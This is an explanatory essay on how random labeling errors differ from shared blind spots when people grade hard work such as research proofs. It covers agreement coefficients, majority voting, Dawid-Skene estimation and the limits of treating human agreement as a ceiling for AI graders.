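# Random Error and Blind Spots in Human Supervision of Hard Tasks

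## What can go wrong when people judge work that is hard for them?

People supervise an AI system by making judgments that are used to train and test it. They write sample answers for it to imitate, choose the better of two replies, mark solutions right or wrong, and draw up the lists of correct answers behind many tests. Most people can do this work on everyday tasks, but even specialists make mistakes on hard ones, such as checking a research-level proof, and AI systems now produce a good deal of work at that level. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) already held that typical people could no longer consistently evaluate the output of language models without help. The search for such help is called scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform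 people at most of the relevant skills.

Random errors and shared blind spots need different remedies. If one specialist out of five is tired and misses a mistake, her four colleagues will probably outvote her. But if all five lack the knowledge needed to spot the mistake, they will all miss it, and adding fifty specialists with the same training would only make the wrong verdict look better supported. It is difficult to establish which kind of error does more damage on hard tasks, partly because a unanimous mistake leaves little evidence that anything went wrong.

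### Where human judgments enter training and testing

A labeler is a person or model that supplies a judgment, called a label, for training or testing. One kind of label is a demonstration, a good answer that the labeler writes and developers train the model to imitate. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, stronger models have largely taken over writing demonstrations, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems.

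Preference comparisons require less of the labeler. She reads two replies to the same request and marks which is better, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Lambert points out that the reply she chooses need not be correct, only better than the other one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a given output. They then adjust the main model so that its outputs earn high ratings from the reward model. No person has to read the outputs at that last stage, so a labeler's judgment can affect many outputs she never saw.

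When a question has a definite answer, developers can skip the reward model and compare the output with a reference answer, which is the answer the question's makers treat as correct. A set of reference answers is called an answer key. Developers reward matches with the key during training and use the share of matches as the score in testing. For less clear-cut questions, they increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another model applies to each reply. Models therefore do much of the scoring now, but Lambert says people still have to create the benchmarks and the correct labels they rely on.

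A proof has no short final answer to compare with a key, so someone has to read it. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on unpublished research problems. Two or three expert referees gave each solution one of four grades, from "essentially flawless" to rejection, and editors then turned the reports into one verdict. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) used a six-step scale from 0 to 1 for university-level proofs, on which a fundamental logical failure earns 0.25 and an oversight in the exposition earns 0.9. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third adjudicated their disagreements. Adjudication means settling a disputed label by discussion, evidence or a more expert reviewer instead of a vote. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) asked its judges to mark each proof "correct" or "incorrect" and let them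 flag a borderline verdict as uncertain. All three procedures reduce a lot of reading and some doubt to a single entry, which may be all that a later user of the data looks at.

### One proof and five graders

Suppose a problem asks for a proof that a random process has the same long-run behaviour from every starting point. An AI system produces a twelve-page proof, which on page nine cites a published theorem for the central step. The theorem is real, but it covers only *almost every* starting point, which in mathematics means all of them except a set that a randomly picked point has probability zero of landing in. The rest of the argument relies on the theorem holding for *every* starting point, so the proof establishes nothing for the exceptions, and the correct label is "incomplete".

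The example is invented, but it resembles a real case. One of the AI solutions in First Proof, also about a random process, cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere. The error occurred at the step that the solution marked as the key point. One referee explained the error in their report, and all three recommended rejection. The editors remarked that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

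Five mathematicians now grade the invented proof, pass or fail, and the majority verdict goes on record.

Four of the five graders notice the mismatch on page nine and fail the proof. The fifth reaches that page at the end of a long afternoon, trusts the citation and passes the proof. On another day she would have caught the mismatch. Her mistake is a random error, which means it varies unpredictably between labelers or occasions and shrinks when someone averages the labels. If each grader independently has a 20% chance of missing the mismatch, a majority vote of five graders is wrong about 6% of the time and a majority vote of fifteen about 0.4%.

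The same four-to-one vote can have another cause. Suppose the dissenting grader sees the gap in the proof but passes it because he thinks any competent probabilist could close it. He passes every proof with a gap he considers closable, so he would pass this one again next month. This is a systematic error, one that recurs predictably, whether in one labeler or in many. JCGM, the committee that maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, adds that the cause of a systematic error may be known or unknown, and that people can correct for an error they know about. A lenient grader is fairly easy to correct for. His colleagues can compare his marks with theirs and adjust for the difference, and in a large pool the strict graders may offset his leniency even without that adjustment.

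A written rule helps too. Abouzaid and colleagues told referees to treat a gap as minor only if they were so sure a mathematician in the field could repair it that they would not need to review the repair. The referees of one solution still debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. The solution relied on a claim that they thought was probably true but that would take substantial work to prove.

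Suppose instead that none of the five has ever worked with the cited theorem. They all vaguely remember it as covering every starting point, so they all pass the proof. This is a blind spot, a systematic error that labelers of a given kind make on the same items, so adding more of these labelers does not remove it. On hard tasks, the usual cause is a capability limit, meaning that a labeler lacks the knowledge, skill or time to judge the item correctly.

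When most graders miss the same flaw, adding graders makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Even if each grader independently had a one-in-five chance of catching the flaw, a majority of five would be wrong about 94% of the time and a majority of fifteen more than 99%. JCGM defines random error as the departure from the average that infinitely many repeated measurements would give, whereas a blind spot is an error in that average. Agreement coefficients, which measure agreement between labelers beyond what chance would produce, don't reveal a blind spot either, because labelers who all make the same mistake still agree. Labelers can also share an error for reasons other than missing knowledge. Casper and colleagues mention that instructions that reward text for satisfying certain constraints can lead a whole group of labelers to prefer evasive replies.

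The remaining problem is ambiguity, a defect or openness in the question that leaves more than one answer defensible. Suppose the question's author had left out "whatever the starting point" and asked only for a proof that the process forgets where it began. That could mean from every starting point or, more loosely, from almost every one, and probabilists prove theorems of both sorts. On the looser reading, page nine contains no gap. If three graders take the strict reading and fail the proof, and two take the looser one and pass it, nobody has made a mistake. The majority verdict then shows only which reading more of the five graders chose.

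*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a real problem with this defect, one of the many questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Problem 741 turns on the "density" of a set of whole numbers, which has more than one definition. An AI system disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, but the question is still open for lower density. An answer key that listed only "true" would therefore be wrong for exact density, right for upper density and premature for lower density. Problem 728 was similarly vague. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that when Kevin Barreto announced a proof by the AI system Aristotle in January 2026, it was unclear whether Aristotle had settled the version Erdős intended.

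Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow from psychology and survey research a way to write most of this down. They treat the error in a single label as a sum:

error = β + ρ + σ

Here β depends on the item, ρ on the labeler's stable habits, and σ on the occasion (fatigue, a noisy room). With labels from *n* people, the average error is β plus the average of the ρ's plus the average of the σ's. If the σ's are independent of one another, the variance of their average falls in proportion to 1/*n*. The average of the ρ's goes to zero only if the pool is balanced between strict and lenient people, and β stays the same however large *n* becomes.

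However, β combines difficulty with ambiguity. A gap that nobody can see and a question with two readings both count toward the same term, although fixing the first requires a better grader and fixing the second requires rewording the question. A blind spot also depends on who is grading. A specialist in this branch of probability would have caught the problem on page nine, so the error depends on both the proof and the kind of grader, and a term for the item alone does not quite describe it.

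### Why hard work invites all of these errors

A long proof has more places to make a mistake than a short one, and checking it takes time that graders may not have. The First Proof referees, for example, read their solutions at a two-day meeting. Many of the solutions were also harder to check because they explained routine steps in meticulous detail but skipped over the most difficult ones with a phrase like "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that did not contain the result. A grader can use up her attention on the routine steps and then reach the weak step in the part of the proof she knows least about.

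A grader's habits can also affect judgments more when the work is hard. Research proofs leave a lot to the reader, and how much they may leave is partly a matter of taste. Fewer people are competent to judge hard work, and they may have learned the subject from the same papers and teachers, which would make their gaps in knowledge overlap. Hard questions may also be more ambiguous, because perhaps only a handful of people have read a new research question before it goes into a test, while generations of students have tested the wording of a textbook exercise. These are reasons to expect each kind of error to grow with difficulty, though not necessarily at the same rate.

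Random errors and blind spots are hard to tell apart from the outside. In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at an earlier set of First Proof problems. Some solutions to those problems proved nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*. OpenAI wrote in *First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had at first thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind because of the organisers' commentary and further analysis by the community. The verdict may have changed because the first readers were in a hurry or because they lacked something the later readers knew.

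The same uncertainty affects any test score. If a model gets 60 out of 100 on a set of hard problems, some of the missing 40 may be its own failures, some may be correct answers that a tired grader or a faulty key marked wrong, and some may be sound answers to a reading of the problem that its author didn't intend. Some of the 60 may be proofs with a gap that the grader missed. A training run that fails to improve a model is just as hard to interpret. The labels may have been too noisy for the model to learn from, or they may have been consistent but wrong.

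Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" compared with feedback from AI models, meaning that it is hard to clean but very reliable afterwards. Casper and colleagues are less hopeful about hard tasks, where they expect human feedback to be biased in unknown ways. They consider mistakes from limited time, attention or care tractable, but they see people's inability to evaluate difficult work as a fundamental limitation that better data collection within the same method cannot fully overcome. The two views may concern different material. Lambert is describing preference data, much of which is about style and tone, and people who judge tone without bias can still all misremember a theorem in the same way.

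### What the diagnosis decides

If the error is random, more labels will fix it, and the only obstacle is their price. Lambert estimates that a single human preference label costs about a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten, and an expert's reading of a twelve-page proof must cost far more. More labels make a blind spot slightly worse, because they increase confidence in a wrong verdict. Fixing it requires a better judge, such as a specialist who knows what the theorem covers, or a different method of checking.

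In mathematics, a program can check a proof without relying on human judgment. Adamczewski and Bloom state each problem of their benchmark in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and accept a solution only if a small trusted program, the Lean kernel, can verify every step. The kernel would reject a proof that applies a theorem about almost every starting point as if it covered every one, even if many mathematicians misremembered the theorem that way. However, some problems are hard to state in Lean, and a model may find a correct argument that it cannot translate into Lean. Most other hard work that people judge, such as a medical opinion, has no equivalent check.

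A proof checker does not resolve ambiguity either. It compares a proof with the statement typed into it, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that passing this check does not establish that the typed statement is faithful to the informal one. Somebody still has to choose between "every" and "almost every". For the Erdős benchmark, Bloom reviewed each statement that software had translated into Lean. Where a problem contained several candidate questions, he picked the one he thought closest to its spirit. Neither more graders nor a stronger proof checker would have helped him make that choice. An ambiguous question needs rewriting, preferably before anyone grades an answer to it.

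## What does agreement between labelers measure?

Many projects have several people label some of the same items and then publish how often those people agreed. They often can't publish accuracy instead, because nobody knows the correct answers before the items are labeled. Equally accurate labelers may agree on two thirds of the items or on all of them, depending on whether they make the same errors. It can therefore be a mistake for people who use the data to be reassured by high agreement, or for a project to revise its instructions because agreement is low, as projects usually do.

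### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is observed agreement, the share of items to which two labelers give the same label. However, two people who guess will also agree some of the time. If both toss a coin for every yes-or-no item, they will agree on about half. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the labelers achieved. It is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

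Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* gives an example in which two people label 100 utterances as statements or requests for information. Both choose "statement" for 20 utterances and "request" for 50, so they agree on 70%. One uses "statement" for 30% of the utterances and the other for 40%. If each labeled at random at those rates, they would both choose "statement" for 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of utterances and "request" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. Chance agreement is therefore 54%, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.35.

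In this form, kappa handles only two labelers, needs a label from both on every item, and treats all disagreements as equally serious. That is a poor fit for graded work. A grader who gives a proof 0.9 where her colleague gave 1 disagrees with him much less than one who gives it 0.25. Krippendorff's alpha removes all three restrictions by counting disagreement between pairs of labels:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

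Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels that different people gave to the same item. Dₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. An item with four labels has six pairs of labels, and an item with two has one. The pairs are weighted so that each label counts once. An item with a single label has no pairs and is left out, so the calculation still works when some labels are missing. For an ordered scale, the researcher also chooses a distance function that counts wide gaps between labels more than narrow ones.

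*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example with four observers, twelve items and 7 of the 48 labels missing. The observers disagree on three items, and on two of those a single observer is one step away from the rest. Alpha is 0.743 if every mismatch counts the same. Treating the values as ranks makes the near misses count less and raises alpha to 0.815. For Artstein and Poesio's 100 utterances, where no labels are missing and the categories have no order, alpha and kappa are almost the same (0.344 and 0.348).

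### When most items belong to one class

Both coefficients can be very low even when the labelers nearly always agree. Artstein and Poesio give the example of a domain in which 95% of utterances are statements. Two people who each label 95% of utterances as statements at random, without reading them, will agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. If two labelers who do read the utterances use the labels at the same rates and agree on 90% of them, kappa is about −0.05.

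The two labelers each marked 5 of the 100 utterances as requests and disagreed on 10, so they never marked the same utterance as a request. All 90 of their agreements were on statements. If the goal was to find requests, the negative kappa is a fair description of how they did.

Such cases are common in real data. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, each labeled 100 texts from each of 14 published political-science studies. They agreed on whether a text concerned fiscal policy for 88% of texts, and alpha was 0.73. They agreed on whether a text concerned commercial issues for 90% of texts, but few texts did, and alpha was 0.37. With only 100 texts and so few positives, changing one label can change alpha a lot. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), all three annotators gave the same label to 84% of the Danish test questions, yet Fleiss' kappa,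 a chance-corrected measure that allows more than two labelers, was 0.25.

In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three people classify 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04. They recommend always using a different coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which assumes less chance agreement the more lopsided the classes are. AC1 was 0.88 for the same labels.

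That advice goes too far, because AC1 would be 0.89 for the two people who never agreed on a request. In the trial data, one of the three raters never used the "community" label, so the 84% agreement is little evidence that the raters could recognise such trials. Zec and colleagues also report that their raters lacked the expertise to tell the rarer trial designs from the most common one. This lack of expertise can push everyone toward the same default answer, which raises both raw agreement and AC1. Similarly, if nearly all of a model's proofs are wrong, graders who reject everything will agree perfectly. Reporting agreement on the rare class separately is safer.

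### Three panels with the same accuracy

Skewed classes are only part of the difficulty. Suppose three panels judge yes-or-no items. The correct answer is "yes" for half the items, and every labeler is right 80% of the time. The labelers err equally often on both classes, so chance agreement is 50% on each panel.

Labelers on panel A make independent errors. Two of them agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), so they agree on 68% of items, which gives a kappa of 0.36.

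On panel B, all the labelers miss the same 10% of items, their blind spot. On the rest, each errs independently one time in nine, which keeps their accuracy at 80%. They agree on every item in the blind spot and on about 80% of the others. Their overall agreement is 82%, and their kappa is 0.64.

On panel C, all the errors are shared. The labelers miss the same 20% of items and agree on everything, so kappa is 1.

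Zec and colleagues repeat a convention that a kappa above 0.6 indicates high agreement and one below 0.4 indicates discordance. Panel A would fail this test and the other two panels would pass, even though their labelers are no more accurate. Panel A is also the only panel whose errors a large enough majority vote would almost eliminate. Reviewing disputed items would not reveal panel B's blind spot either. Its labelers disagree only on items outside the blind spot, so reviewers would never see the items that everyone got wrong.

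Low agreement doesn't rule out a blind spot. Suppose the labelers on a fourth panel all miss the same 10% of items and are each right on about 77% of the rest, with independent errors. They agree 68% of the time, with a kappa of 0.36, the same as panel A, but they are right on only 69% of the items. Low agreement can also come from lenient graders or ambiguous questions rather than random error.

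Low agreement does limit how accurate labelers can be. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves that labelers' average accuracy is at most about the square root of the average agreement between pairs. The proof assumes that each item has one correct label and that a labeler is never less likely to be right when another is right. The limit is 82% for panel A, close to the true accuracy of 80%. It is less informative when labelers share more errors, rising to 91% for panel B and 100% for panel C.

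Agreement measures reproducibility, meaning whether similar labelers with the same instructions would produce the same labels again. Artstein and Poesio consider this a prerequisite for showing that labels are correct, but they warn that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, mentions that agreement can also rise for bad reasons, such as tight deadlines that encourage superficial judgments or experts with similar backgrounds who reinforce each other's biases.

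A single model that repeats itself is an extreme case. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small language models score 300 answers three times each. One of them, LLaMA-3-8B, gave 97.3% of the answers the same score all three times. Yet its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average ratings of nine people, and they were 23 points higher on a 100-point scale. Treating the three runs as three labelers would produce a result very similar to panel C.

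### Human agreement as a ceiling for AI graders

Developers who want a model to grade commonly compare its agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, and treat the second figure as the most a model could achieve. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound for a classifier. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) is more cautious, advising that if people agree only moderately, nobody should expect a model to match the human labels almost perfectly.

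The cautious version is correct, but the claim of an upper bound is wrong. Each labeler on panels A, B and C is right 80% of the time, so a flawless grader would agree with any of them 80% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.60 on all three panels. The table compares this kappa with the supposed ceiling and with the kappa of a second grader that makes all of a panel's shared errors and no others.

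| Panel | Kappa between two labelers | Kappa between a labeler and a flawless grader | Kappa between a labeler and a grader with only the panel's shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (independent errors) | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B (some shared errors) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| C (all errors shared) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

On panel A the flawless grader easily passes the ceiling, because only one person's random errors lower its agreement with that person, while both people's errors lower the agreement between two people. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated this with two annotators who applied the same rule noisily. A simple model trained only on their noisy labels learned the rule and reached an average kappa of about 0.35 with each annotator, while the annotators reached only 0.16 with each other. Richie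 and colleagues also cite an earlier count of 20 real systems that passed the ceiling. A model can still fall short of it, for example if it lacks information that the annotators use.

In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 images. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.53, using a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. The AI grader's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 with each person and 0.73 with their majority verdict, which was higher than the kappa between any two people. The comparison with the majority slightly favours the grader, because a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's. A fairer test compares correlations with averages. The grader's correlation with the average of all four people was 0.70, while each person's correlation with the average of the other three was between 0.59 and 0.66. The paper concludes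 that replacing the grader with a fifth person would not make the measurement more reliable. That is reasonable for random error, but a grader that shared the four people's mistakes would also have scored well.

The ceiling also depends on which measure of human agreement one uses. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored 140 speech samples from language learners. Pairs of raters correlated at 0.39 on average, while a single rater correlated at about 0.6 with the average of all 80. Averaging removed almost all the random error, so an automated scorer could in theory reach a correlation of 0.99 with that average. A scorer at 0.75 would therefore beat a typical rater and still have a lot of room to improve. But if all 80 raters marked down an accent they found unfamiliar, the average would preserve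 that error, and a scorer could reach 0.99 only by copying it.

Panels B and C have this problem. On both, the flawless grader scores below the human ceiling and below the grader with the shared errors, so a developer who picked the grader that agreed best with people would pick the wrong one.

Shared errors also undermine a proof by Xu and colleagues that a model's true accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement with the aggregated human label. They use this result to certify models as better than the average annotator. On yes-or-no items, the proof assumes that the model is right at least half the time when the human label is wrong. A model that copies panel C violates this assumption because it is wrong whenever the panel is. It matches every human label but is wrong on 20% of the items.

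### Fourteen tasks on which models and people struggle together

Nakamura and colleagues compared people and models without assuming that the people were right. The three authors, who were PhD students in political science, and 13 language models from 2024 to 2026 labeled the same texts under the same written rules. On the seven tasks where the authors agreed most, their average alpha with each other was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an average alpha with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the authors' average alpha fell to 0.28 and those same twelve models' averages fell to between 0.29 and 0.44, so each of the twelve agreed with the authors at least slightly more than the authors agreed with each other.

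Some of this parallel fall probably comes from how alpha is calculated. On three of the seven low-agreement tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, which lowers alpha for both people and models. The authors still agreed on 85% to 90% of the texts in those three tasks.

Nakamura and colleagues' comparison of individual texts is better evidence because it uses raw agreement. They set aside one author's label and checked whether the other two authors agreed. On the seven high-agreement tasks, the models matched the held-out label 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when they didn't. The models also disagreed more with one another on texts that the authors labeled differently. Five specialists then labeled small sets of texts from two of the studies. They agreed 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most and 60% on those where the models agreed least.

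This shows that people and models tend to find the same texts difficult, and that a model's low agreement with people on such texts is weak evidence against the model. It leaves open why the texts are difficult. Nakamura and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the texts or the rules, but careful readers would also disagree about a text whose one correct label is hard to work out.

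Nakamura and colleagues have direct evidence of ambiguity for one task. When they rewrote its rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, alpha among the authors rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too. Unclear rules had evidently caused a good part of the disagreement. But a rule can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate, and they warn that coding every unclear text as "no" could do this.

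We learn even less from the study about the texts on which everyone agreed. If the authors and the models all misread a text in the same way, that text would count as clear. This could happen because models learn from human writing and may have picked up some of the same misreadings. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe the truth and that their own untrained coding probably understates what a trained team would achieve. They still conclude that agreement leaves little reason to prefer careful human coders to recent models on quality alone. But because coders and models can share the same mistakes, their agreement on a text is also little reason to trust either of them on it.

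## How can random error be told apart from a shared blind spot?

Agreement coefficients don't reveal errors that all labelers make, so it helps to break a label into parts and ask which comparison reveals each part.

### The parts of a label

Suppose several people mark a proof out of 100. The sum of errors that Chew and colleagues use needs one more term here, for the way a particular grader reacts to a particular proof:

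label = μ + β + ρ + δ + σ

μ is the mark the proof deserves, and δ is a grader's quirk on this proof, perhaps a fondness for its method. β is narrower than in Chew and colleagues' version and means only the error that the whole pool of graders shares on this proof. ρ and σ are still the grader's stable habits and the noise of the occasion, but ρ is now relative to the rest of the pool. If the whole pool is too lenient, that counts toward β, so ρ, δ and σ each average to zero across the pool.

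Now pick *n* graders from the pool at random and average their marks. Every mark contains the same β, so the average contains it too, while the other parts partly cancel. If V stands for the variance of each part, the expected squared error of the average is

β² + (V_ρ + V_δ + V_σ) / n

Say the shared error is 10 marks and the other three parts have standard deviations of 6, 8 and 10. One grader is then typically off by about 17 marks, the average of five graders by about 12, and the average of fifty by 10.2. Adding more graders cannot bring the typical error below 10. One grader who marked the proof fifty times, forgetting it each time, would still be off by about 14, because repetition shrinks only σ.

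Different study designs isolate different parts:

| Comparison | Parts it reveals |
|---|---|
| One labeler's marks for the same item on two occasions | σ |
| Two labelers' marks for the same item | ρ, δ and σ together |
| Two labelers' average gap over many items | ρ |
| The pool's average mark and an outside reference | β |

In a study with both repeats and several labelers, subtracting the other two parts from the second row also gives δ. β drops out of the first three comparisons because it is in every mark. Comparing different proofs doesn't reveal it either, because a proof that deserves 60 and gets 10 marks too many from everyone looks just like a proof that deserves 70.

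### Asking the same people again

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. They rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, and no second rating differed from the first by more than one point. Yet agreement between raters, measured by alpha, was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. Much of the disagreement about meaning therefore probably came from stable differences between the raters, although one-point shifts can also lower alpha if most ratings are close together.

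Retests are harder to interpret when the labelers' understanding of the task changes in between. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, but only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. If the rounds had differed only by occasion noise, each annotator should have matched her own earlier scores at least as well as she matched her colleague's new ones, because she would have brought the same habits to both rounds. Both annotators had probably changed how they understood the task, and in a similar direction.

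Retests also cost time and money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that the extra work can make people careless or relax their standards. If the retest comes too soon, labelers may remember their first answers.

### What a majority vote leaves behind

A majority vote on yes-or-no labels has the same kind of floor, even though labels don't add up the way marks do. The table gives the share of items the majority gets wrong in panel A (independent errors), panel B (a blind spot covering 10% of items) and panel C (all errors shared).

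| Labelers per item | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 20% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 10.0% | 20% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 10% | 20% |

With five labelers, panel B's majority is wrong on the 10% of items in the blind spot and, through random error, on about another 1%. Five labelers have already removed most of the random error, so adding ten more barely lowers the error rate. A project team that tracked how often verdicts changed as new labels came in would see panel B's verdicts settle much sooner than panel A's, and might well conclude that panel B was better.

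### Two worlds with the same labels

Nobody can determine these floors from the labels alone. Panel B's labels could have come from either of two worlds. In one, the panel is wrong about every item in its blind spot. In the other, the correct answers to those items are reversed, so the panel is right about all of them. Each labeler is then 90% accurate instead of 80%, and the majority vote of a large enough panel makes no mistakes. The labels are identical in both worlds, so any statistic computed from them, such as a vote count, agreement coefficient or retest result, is identical too.

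*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) proves a general version of this. The paper considers AI agents that screen items for a human assessor, but the result applies to any labelers who perceive an item only through some shared representation of it. Suppose the graders notice only that a certain kind of proof cites a well-known theorem at the central step. If 30% of such proofs misapply the theorem, the graders can't tell the sound ones from the unsound ones, and every way of combining their verdicts will be wrong on at least 30% of these proofs, however many graders there are. The distribution of verdicts also stays the same whatever the true percentage is, so the verdicts can't be used to estimate it.

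We can still choose between the two worlds by making an assumption about how labelers err, as the best-known method for estimating accuracy without an answer key does.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to estimate error rates in patient records for which the true response was unavailable. Their model assumes that each item has one true class and that, among items of the same class, labelers err independently of one another.

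The simplest case shows why this is enough. Suppose three labelers give yes-or-no labels and each is equally accurate on both classes. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be their accuracies and A₁₂ the share of items on which the first two agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which works out to

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The other two pairs give similar equations, so there are three equations for three unknown accuracies, and

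(2p₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

On panel A, every pair agrees on 68% of items. The right-hand side is 0.36, so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.6 and the estimated accuracy is 80%, which is correct. But the square root could also be −0.6, which would make every labeler 20% accurate. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that reversing all the true answers and swapping the error rates leaves the observed labels unchanged. Choosing between the two roots therefore requires an assumption, such as that a particular labeler does better than chance.

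The full model gives each labeler a separate error rate for each class. It estimates the rates by alternating between two steps, usually starting from the majority vote. In one step, it treats the current guesses about the true classes as correct and counts how often each labeler departs from them. In the other, it uses those error rates to update the guesses:

P(true class is k) ∝ π_k × θ₁ × θ₂ × θ₃ …

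π_k is how common class *k* is, and each θ is the probability that a labeler would give the label she gave if the class were *k*. The steps repeat until the numbers settle. A labeler with 90% accuracy can then outvote two with 60%. If she says "yes", they both say "no" and the classes are equally common, the odds are 9 to 2.25 in her favour, or 80%.

This can help a lot when the assumption holds. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated labelers who missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. With three labels per item, a majority vote recovered 79% of the true labels, and the Dawid-Skene model recovered 88%.

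Multiplying the θ's is valid only if the errors are independent. On panel B, pairs agree on 82% of items, and the same calculation gives an accuracy of 90% instead of 80%. On panel C, it gives 100%. In effect, the method always treats shared answers as correct.

With three labelers from panel B, the model's fit does not show that the estimate is wrong, because the estimate exactly reproduces the frequency of every combination of labels. With five, the labelers would agree unanimously on more items than the model predicts, but that could mean either that some items are easy for everyone or that everyone gets some items wrong.

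In *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, Pepe and Janes (2007) derived formulas of this kind for three medical tests and concluded that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails. In *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers*, Spencer (2008) collected cases in which researchers could compare such estimates with a trusted reference. In one case, 666 people took three hearing tests. Judged against the reference, the first test wrongly flagged 40% of those without impairment, but the model's estimate was 13%.

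In another case, researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a very low or failing grade. According to the registrar's records, 26% of those who had received a D or F did not report it on the first question, but the model's estimate was 2%. People who have forgotten a bad grade or don't want to report it are likely to leave it out however the question is worded, so the model counts them as never having had one. Spencer shows that such models underestimate error rates under fairly common conditions.

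One approach is to model the errors that judges share. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, did this with six AI judges. Replacing a weighted vote that assumes the judges err independently with their model raised accuracy from 82% to 90% on relevance, from 72% to 79% on toxicity and from 61% to 68% on summaries. They also prove that methods based on independence can keep making errors no matter how many judges one adds.

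These are real gains, but whoever builds the model has to assume what form the dependence takes. In Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, adding terms for dependence left more unknowns than the data could determine. The National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* describes work by the statisticians Paul Albert and Lori Dodd, who found it nearly impossible to tell rival models of dependence apart using only the test results. When they added trusted answers for even a small percentage of cases, the choice of model hardly mattered.

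Ambiguous items violate a different assumption, that each item has one true class. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that the model rated people as incompetent when they held a legitimate minority view on what is safe. Weighting the labels by estimated accuracy then removes evidence that the question has two defensible answers.

### Evidence from outside the labels

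For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec reviewed 132 publications on labeling quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on labeling projects. They conclude that problems that look the same in the finished labels can need different remedies, depending on their source. Outside evidence can help identify the source, although each kind has its own weaknesses.

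One option is to plant items with known answers. An organiser could take a sound proof, replace the main theorem it cites with one that holds for almost every starting point but not all, and mix the altered proof in with the others to be graded. The errors look random if a different fifth of the graders misses each planted flaw, but the graders share a blind spot if nearly all of them miss the same flaws and catch the rest.

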